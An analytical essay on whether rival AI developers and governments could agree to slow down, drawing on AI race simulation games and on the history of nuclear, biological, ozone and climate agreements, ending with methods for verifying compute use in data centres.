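Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and race one another to develop AI. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years saw several patterns recur. Racing made the situation less stable. Players negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

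These patterns come from the facilitators' experience, so they do not provide a rate of cooperation that can be compared with the laboratory results. The designers also decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is. If careless development leads to disaster under the rules, a disaster in the game is poor evidence that carelessness would cause one in reality. The players' trouble with agreements is more informative, because they decide for themselves whether to trust one another.

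RAND's exercises have involved more officials but provide less evidence about racing. In the format described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis, and they work out how the United States should respond. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which is about 13 players per run at two hours a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

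Several of the scenarios are about misuse or loss of control. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Participants in the "robot insurgency" exercise by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, wanted governments to have a detailed response plan and stronger infrastructure before such a crisis began.

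Exercises like these can reveal gaps in a government's preparations, but they are a poor test of coordination because the participants are all on the same side and the designers write the crisis in advance. To learn whether officials would accept a mutual slowdown, RAND would need a second team that could refuse it or cheat.

### Findings that recur across the designs

The most consistent finding about people is that their restraint depends on what they see others do or expect them to do. Players in the AI race tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, and groups in the threshold games cooperated when they had good reason to trust one another's pledges. Language models showed no common pattern. The rival's last move best predicted unsafe play by Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. For human developers, the finding about people favours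 Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals respond to each other over Tan's assumption that a rival will go ahead regardless.

Pledges do little to restrain people who gain by breaking them. Almost all of Barrett and Dannenberg's students kept their pledges when they knew the threshold for danger, but fewer than one in five did when it was most uncertain. The fragile agreements in Intelligence Rising fit this result, although the evidence from that game is much less rigorous. Early conduct also tends to last. Players who started the AI race unsafely often continued that way, and Tavoni's groups kept to an unfair pattern that software had imposed on them. Restraint among developers may therefore be easier to establish at the start of a dangerous period than to restore later.

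The experiments had different results on whether greater danger makes people more careful. Raising the risk from 50% to 90% increased the number of successful groups in Milinski's game from one to five, while raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference in the AI race. One possible reason is that Milinski's students could remove the danger by reaching a target together, whereas players who slowed down in the race risked losing the prize to a rival. If that is right, warnings about superintelligence will do more to slow developers if they come with a common limit that makes everyone safe.

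## How nuclear, biological and environmental risks were brought under agreement

International agreements already limit nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases. Some have worked very well, while governments have broken or ignored others. How much a country gave up by keeping its promise, and whether others could tell if it didn't, mattered more to these outcomes than how frightening the danger was.

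### The race for the atomic bomb

Physicists acting privately were the first to try to hold back nuclear weapons. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that fission might start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb, and in early 1939 he asked other researchers to keep quiet about it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that the plan failed because one team, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway. Its April article showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed.

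Fear of a German bomb then became the main motive for most of the scientists who pressed for an American one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak it employed one in a thousand Americans. Germany had started early but gave its programme only moderate support. Its physicists also seem to have missed the need for fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb fizzles instead of exploding. The German programme "did not progress far" (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021), and in 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb.

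Americans had no way of knowing this in 1939, and the fear of a German rival that led them to start the project was reasonable. By the end of 1944 they had good evidence that Germany had given up, yet the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because of this evidence, but hardly any of his colleagues did. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

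The missile gap of the late 1950s was a similar mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that American officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. Better intelligence might have delayed missiles that now leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating controls, but they did not. But after Hiroshima, the American government seriously considered giving up its monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and carry out every nuclear activity with a military use. It would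 also spread its plants among many countries, so no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it much tougher. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the Security Council veto would not apply to atomic matters. It first required a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage.

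The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days. Under his plan, states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. The Baruch Plan would have required it to disclose both the research and the supplies at the start.

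In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. As *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts, the UN commission that had debated the plan closed in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. Meanwhile, the arms race raised the number of nuclear weapons from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

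Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, and they wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Even with goodwill, any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed military secrets that the Soviet Union thought it needed to survive.

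In simple models of an assurance game, better information makes cooperation easier. These models leave out the drawbacks that inspections can have. If those drawbacks outweigh the benefit of the agreement, both sides may refuse a deal they would otherwise want. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from one case, but they find it striking that such a radical plan became official policy in the country that had the most to lose from it.

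### From the Cuban crisis to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war and made both more willing to negotiate. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) notes that the ban responded to public alarm about radioactive fallout but did little to slow the growth of arsenals, because testing continued underground.

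The 1963 ban covered the tests that each side could detect from a distance. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and negotiators could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Leaving out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspections, which had also helped defeat the Baruch Plan, but it made the treaty much less ambitious. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

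The agreements of the 1970s similarly limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Deep cuts came only with the treaties of the late 1980s and afterwards, when relations were improving. In Woolf's account, the two governments decided that they could meet their security needs with fewer weapons and wrote the lower numbers into treaties. The treaties may therefore deserve less credit for the cuts than their timing suggests. But they provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data, which made it safer for each side to make the cuts.

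The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) addressed competition among states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and IAEA inspectors check that those without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them.

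In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined. The treaty is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. The United States also promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes.

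Inspectors also missed a large secret weapons programme that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running alongside its declared sites. They discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained stronger powers, but only in countries that accept them. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that inspectors had been visiting. Other governments could conclude that opening a site to inspectors doesn't protect it from attack and may help an enemy find it.

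Disputes over Iran also divided the treaty's members at their review conference in May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the United States accused Iran of blocking inspectors, while Iran condemned two American and Israeli attacks in less than eight months. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. In Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president calls this "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's legal obligations remain in force despite the failed conference.

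### Nuclear restraint after New START

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. That is 83% below the peak of about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the fall came in the 1990s. Russia has 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620. About 4,000 warheads are on missiles or at bases with aircraft that could carry them, and roughly 2,100 of those are ready for use at short notice.

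The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 over the latest year, while the number available to armed forces rose by 141, to 9,745. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this was the ninth yearly rise in a row. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, expects new warheads to outpace dismantling soon, which would end the total's long decline.

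New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Russia then said it would stay within them as long as the United States did. The American government wants a new treaty that also covers China, which refuses to join talks because its arsenal is much smaller.

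Nearly eight months later, there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). This resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each side holds back while it sees the other doing so. But both countries are becoming less able to see what the other is doing. NTI, an American nuclear-risk non-profit, warns that losing the treaty's exchange of information encourages each side to plan for the worst. Eight months is also a short test, since expanding a nuclear force takes time.

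In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). For now, the remaining restraint on the size of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals is voluntary.

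### A research pause that biologists kept

Biologists have voluntarily paused dangerous work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium, but held off after colleagues warned that the bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

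Laboratories were competing for discoveries and prizes, and one that ignored the letter could have gained a lead. As far as anyone knows, none ignored it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

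Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on public money. The pause lasted only months and covered a small part of biology. Researchers who took risks would have been the first exposed. Commercial pressure was still weak, since Genentech, which pioneered the industry, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should act on such concerns early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

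The feared epidemics never came, and regulators relaxed the guidelines within a few years. The pause therefore shows that competing scientists can stop together when they are unsure of the danger, but not that they would stop for long if they had much to lose by stopping. The conference also left out biological weapons, which depended on government decisions.

A more recent appeal concerns mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and scientists may eventually be able to build bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and viruses might fail to recognise these mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), written by 38 scientists, called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to support attempts to do so.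 Some of the 38 had been working towards creating them.

The scientists who appealed against creating mirror bacteria thought the organisms were at least a decade away. Abstaining requires little sacrifice because nobody yet has a product or a lead to lose, and scientists can make useful mirror molecules without building a whole organism. But researchers have to heed the appeal for decades, while the tools become easier to use, and a single successful laboratory would defeat it.

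### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap means of mass killing. The United States seemed to lose very little by giving up these weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly 190 countries have joined.

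The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly began expanding its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox, and many of these people worked in institutes that claimed to be doing civilian research.

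In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Full details of the violation, which had lasted about twenty years, emerged only after Soviet scientists defected and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

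Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating too. If so, the convention failed even as an assurance game, because neither side could convince the other that it had stopped. A state that believed its rivals had stopped might have valued a secret arsenal even more, because it would have been the only one. Without inspections, the Soviet Union had a reason to cheat whether or not it believed the United States was cheating.

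Negotiators spent years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The first objection had some force, because vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers and a small team can destroy the evidence quickly. But the failure left the convention with only a few permanent staff and no routine way of checking whether members comply.

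Experience with chemical weapons suggests that inspection can work even for dual-use technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for international inspections and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that member states had declared. However, inspectors could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined. Inspection is also harder for biological weapons, because a few tubes of bacteria are harder to find than large stocks of a chemical.

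Rivals have also cooperated successfully against disease. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union supplied much of the vaccine for the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the United States provided money and experts. Every country benefited from ending the disease, and none could gain an advantage over others by letting it persist at home. Yet the Soviet Union was preparing smallpox as a weapon during the same years, so the two governments could cooperate fully on one part of a danger without cooperating at all on another.

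### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. It first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments ended nearly all production.

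Every country now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and in the 2060s over Antarctica.

The cost of complying was unusually low. A 1988 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing down CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion up to the year 2165. The benefits, including fewer skin cancers, would be worth over $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted, and about $3.6 trillion if all did. On these figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it would gain even by acting alone.

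Only a few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont at first opposed limits, but came to support an international agreement in 1986, when it expected American regulation and was developing promising substitutes. A national rule would have put it at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, whereas an international one would create a worldwide market for the new chemicals.

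The treaty also gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country outside the treaty risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. To avoid burdening the first countries to join, the treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

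Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without entering any factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The measurements exposed the cheating in time to correct it, and emissions fell sharply soon after China tightened enforcement.

### Why climate agreements have done less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but only for industrial countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, though the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

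Emissions have continued to rise. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme put the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3% more than in 2023 and roughly 50% more than in 1990. It projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some of that improvement comes from national policies and some from the rapid fall in the price of solar panels and batteries, so it is hard to say how much the agreement itself achieved.

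In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, explained why it is hard to get countries to join treaties and stay in them. Because no world government can force them to, a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simple version of Barrett's argument, there are 100 identical countries. It costs a country $9.5 billion to cut its emissions, and each country's cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of $1 billion.

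1. A country that cuts alone pays 9.5 to gain 1, so it does not cut.
2. If all 100 cut, each gains 100 − 9.5, or $90.5 billion.
3. Treaty members choose whatever is best for them as a group. With nine members, each cut brings the group 9 and costs 9.5, so none of them cuts. With ten members, each cut brings the group 10, so all of them do.
4. With exactly ten members, each gains 10 − 9.5, or $0.5 billion. If one leaves, the other nine stop cutting and the one that left gains nothing. Nobody wants to leave.
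5. An eleventh country would pay 9.5 to gain 1. It does better outside, where it already enjoys $10 billion of benefits for free.

The treaty therefore stops at ten members and achieves a tenth of the possible gain. If cutting emissions instead cost $95.5 billion per country, the same reasoning shows that the treaty would attract 96 members, but full cooperation would bring each country only $4.5 billion. In this model, treaties attract fewer members when there is more to gain from cooperation.

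A trade penalty can change this result. In the first case, if each outsider loses $0.2 billion for every member that refuses to trade with it, joining still has a net cost of $8.5 billion, but staying out now costs $0.2 billion times the number of members. Once there are 43 members, staying out costs $8.6 billion, so every remaining country prefers to join. The penalty turns the problem into an assurance game in which the main difficulty is reaching 43 members. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and its minimum number of ratifications fit this pattern well.

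The same method is much harder to apply to climate change. CFCs went into a limited range of products, but almost everything countries trade takes energy to make. A penalty large enough to matter would hurt the countries imposing it and might start a trade war. The European Union is trying a narrow version, with a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods from 2026. Substitutes for fossil fuels are also improving, and by lowering the cost of compliance they may eventually do more than any penalty to encourage it.

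Real countries differ from those in the model. China and the United States are large enough to gain noticeably from their own cuts, and some governments act out of concern for others or under pressure from voters. That may explain why many countries have done more than the model predicts, but their promises still fall short of what would keep warming below 2°C.

### Luck and near misses

Agreements were only part of the reason the older dangers did not cause a global catastrophe. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. At the height of the crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships is said to have wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then displayed a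 massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

Eighty years without a nuclear war since 1945 are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If the chance of war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for that long, and at 2% a year, a 20% chance. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with either a safe system or a moderately dangerous one that has been lucky.

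Luck helped with the other dangers too. During the Sverdlovsk leak, the wind carried the spores away from the centre of a city of more than a million people. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished twenty years earlier returned, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and spread around the world, but it was fairly mild. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, observed that industry could have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs, so the world might then have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

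Ozone depletion is the only one of the four problems on course to be solved. Nuclear arsenals could still kill a large share of humanity, nobody routinely checks for biological weapons, and emissions have not started a lasting decline.

### Features that help or hinder agreement

The table compares the main attempts on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Attempt | Cost of complying | Could others detect cheating? | Penalty for cheating or staying out | Result |
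|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high for both superpowers | Only through intrusive inspections | Force, free of any veto | Never adopted |
| Test ban, 1963 | Low, since underground tests continued | Yes, from a distance | Rivals could resume testing | Signatories largely complied, but arsenals grew |
| NPT, 1970 | Low for most states, high for a few | Usually, through inspectors | Sanctions and lost nuclear trade | Nine nuclear states |
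| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low for the United States | Rarely | Almost none | Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| DNA research pause, 1974 | A few months' delay | Partly, in a small field | Lost reputation | No known violations |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Low, with help for poorer countries | Yes, in the air | Loss of trade | About 99% phased out |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | High | Mostly, from national data and satellites | None | Emissions still rising |

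No single feature guarantees that an agreement will succeed. Countries can estimate one another's carbon emissions fairly well, but that achieves little when compliance is expensive and falling short carries no penalty. The United States gave up little by agreeing to ban biological weapons because it saw little military value in them, but Soviet leaders disagreed and expected to get away with violating the ban. The Montreal Protocol did much better than the other agreements, probably because compliance was inexpensive, violations were visible and countries that stayed out faced a penalty.

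Timing and the order of steps also mattered. Biologists paused their research before there was an industry to resist them, and mirror life researchers are trying to do the same. The Baruch Plan came after one superpower had the bomb and the other had decided to get it, and each side's proposal would have left the other exposed during the transition. Under the test ban, by contrast, all parties took on the same obligation at the same time.

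Having few parties helped in some cases but was not essential. Two superpowers could bargain directly over missiles, and a few chemical companies could switch products together. The NPT worked with far more countries, partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce. Inspectors therefore have something definite to look for, which they would not have if a few individuals had a pathogen.

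Visible harm made agreement more likely, as with the ozone hole and the Cuban crisis, but biologists acted on a danger nobody had seen. Agreement did not require friendly relations either, since the superpowers agreed on the test ban and the biological weapons ban while they were enemies, though their deepest nuclear cuts had to wait until they trusted each other more.

There are too few cases to cleanly separate the effects of low compliance costs, good monitoring and strong penalties. The three tend to occur together, partly because governments accept strict rules more readily when they have to do little to comply. The Montreal Protocol's trade penalty may have looked effective mainly because few countries had much reason to stay out.

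All the treaties also took time. Nuclear weapons had existed for 18 years before the first major treaty limited their testing, and 13 years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. During those years governments could see the danger develop, and when proposals failed, they could negotiate again.

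## Whether AI is harder to bring under agreement than the other three

AI resembles each of the older dangers in some respects. A few organisations lead its development, as with nuclear weapons, and copies of it spread easily, as pathogens do. Its developers profit from the activity that creates the danger, as fossil fuel companies do. The table separates ozone from climate because governments have nearly eliminated ozone-destroying chemicals, while greenhouse gas emissions are still rising.

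| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Nine nuclear states and others that could build a bomb | Every state, and possibly small groups | A few chemical companies and their governments | Nearly every country and industry | A few frontier developers and their governments, then many followers |
| Private profit from the dangerous activity | Small | Small | Moderate, with substitutes | Very large | Large |
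| Knowledge of where danger begins | Good | Poor for engineered pathogens | Good | Partial | Poor |
| Visibility of breaches | Usually good | Poor | Good | Mostly good | Good for large data centres, poor for what they do |
| Warning events | Hiroshima, the Cuban crisis | Natural pandemics, laboratory leaks | The ozone hole | Gradual warming | Security incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Time available | Decades | Decades so far | Decades | Decades | Possibly a few years |
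| Could one party's failure harm everyone? | Yes, by starting a war | Yes, by releasing a contagious pathogen | Only slightly | Only slightly, except for the largest emitters | Yes, by losing control of superintelligence |

### Who has to agree, and what they would lose

An agreement on the most advanced AI would need few countries to sign, because the American and Chinese governments have authority over most of the leading developers. A climate agreement has to change what nearly every country and industry does. Frontier AI developers also depend on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them treat chips as the nearest equivalent of uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects that few suppliers can make.

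That comparison holds only until a model exists. A country that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but anyone who copies a model's trained parameters has a finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than the developer used to train it. An agreement on AI would therefore need fewer signatories than one on climate change, but AI would be harder to keep from non-signatories than nuclear weapons are.

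Private profit is a bigger obstacle to an agreement on AI than it was to agreements on nuclear weapons or ozone. Governments pay for nuclear weapons and earn no revenue from them, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. AI developers earn money from the capability of their systems, so a limit on capability also limits their future income.

It is less clear that AI is harder than climate change in this respect, because a limit on new models would leave existing ones on sale. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. The paper's proposed slowdown would change those shares to 20% and 51%. The company would give up a possible lead, and investors who had paid for rapid progress might object, but it could serve more customers. An oil company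 that had to stop selling oil, by contrast, would lose its current income.

### When one failure harms everyone

If a country that produces 1% of the world's greenhouse gases leaves a climate agreement, the other members can still achieve almost as much, but a single developer that lost control of superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint worthless. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state that takes precautions on its own may weaken its industry and still face the same hazards from other states' AI.

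An agreement that some developers refuse to join could still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one, for a total chance of about 18%. If nine of them adopt precautions that cut their own risk to 0.2% and the tenth does not, the total falls to about 4%. But if the tenth developer's own risk is 15%, the same agreement reduces the total only from about 29% to 17%. The agreement would therefore reduce risk most by including the least careful developers, who are also the least likely to join. The benefit would be smaller still if the outsider took the lead and built more dangerous systems than it otherwise would have.

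The shared danger also gives rival developers a reason to agree, provided they believe in it, because a loss of control would harm the winner of the race too. All-out nuclear war gives rivals the same reason, but climate change gives them a weaker one, since rich countries can hope to adapt. An agreement on AI would need nearly complete membership, about as much as one on contagious pathogens would.

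### The danger line, warnings and time

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material is dangerous. The IAEA plans its inspections around a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough to make a bomb. AI has no comparable figure. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a dangerous-capability test without knowing whether that limit kept people safe.

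Governments can agree on a limit without knowing exactly where danger begins. The target of keeping warming below 2°C is partly a political choice, and an equally arbitrary limit on AI would at least give developers something to watch for in one another's conduct. But each developer would know that a small breach was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed under similar conditions in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. In this respect, AI is harder to bring under agreement than nuclear weapons and ozone, and about as hard as engineered pathogens.

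Critics in Hatz's review also object that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to create a consensus about the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues in reply that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. The history of the older dangers suggests that a shocking event is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, and biologists paused their DNA research before any accident had occurred.

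Even so, Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or alarming experimental results could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But a warning about loss of control is useful only if people can contain the failure behind it, and companies can easily treat such a failure as a fault to fix. The warnings about AI have therefore been less persuasive than the measurements that revealed the ozone hole, which nobody could explain away. AI is still not clearly worse off than biology was in 1974.

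AI compares worst on the time available to reach an agreement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent estimate that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. If progress continues at close to this speed, an agreement that takes 13 years, as the Montreal Protocol did, will probably come too late.

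Governments can sometimes move much faster. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been discussing a ban for years and could monitor it with existing equipment. To move that fast on AI, negotiators would need draft terms and working inspection methods before a crisis made agreement possible.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. From outside, however, nobody can tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Baker and colleagues divide the work of verification into four checks:

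1. The country has no hidden data centres or large collections of chips.
2. Declared activities account for all the computing power in known data centres.
3. The declared models and their outputs really came from those activities.
4. The models, data and code follow the agreed rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that secret data centres would be hard to find and recommends tracking the chips instead. A register could record each chip's movements from the factory to its data centre, and inspectors could check a random sample. The register would miss chips that a country had smuggled earlier or made in a secret factory.

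Inspectors would then compare how much computing a site could have done with how much its owner declared. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the owner can account for only 200 million, including idle time, inspectors would have to ask about the other 16 million. Power meters could show when chips were busy, and devices on the network could record the data passing between chips.

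*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also restrict the connections between chips. Large training runs usually need faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow connections would make a secret training run harder. If inspectors still could not be sure what certain chips were doing, the chips' owners would have to switch them off.

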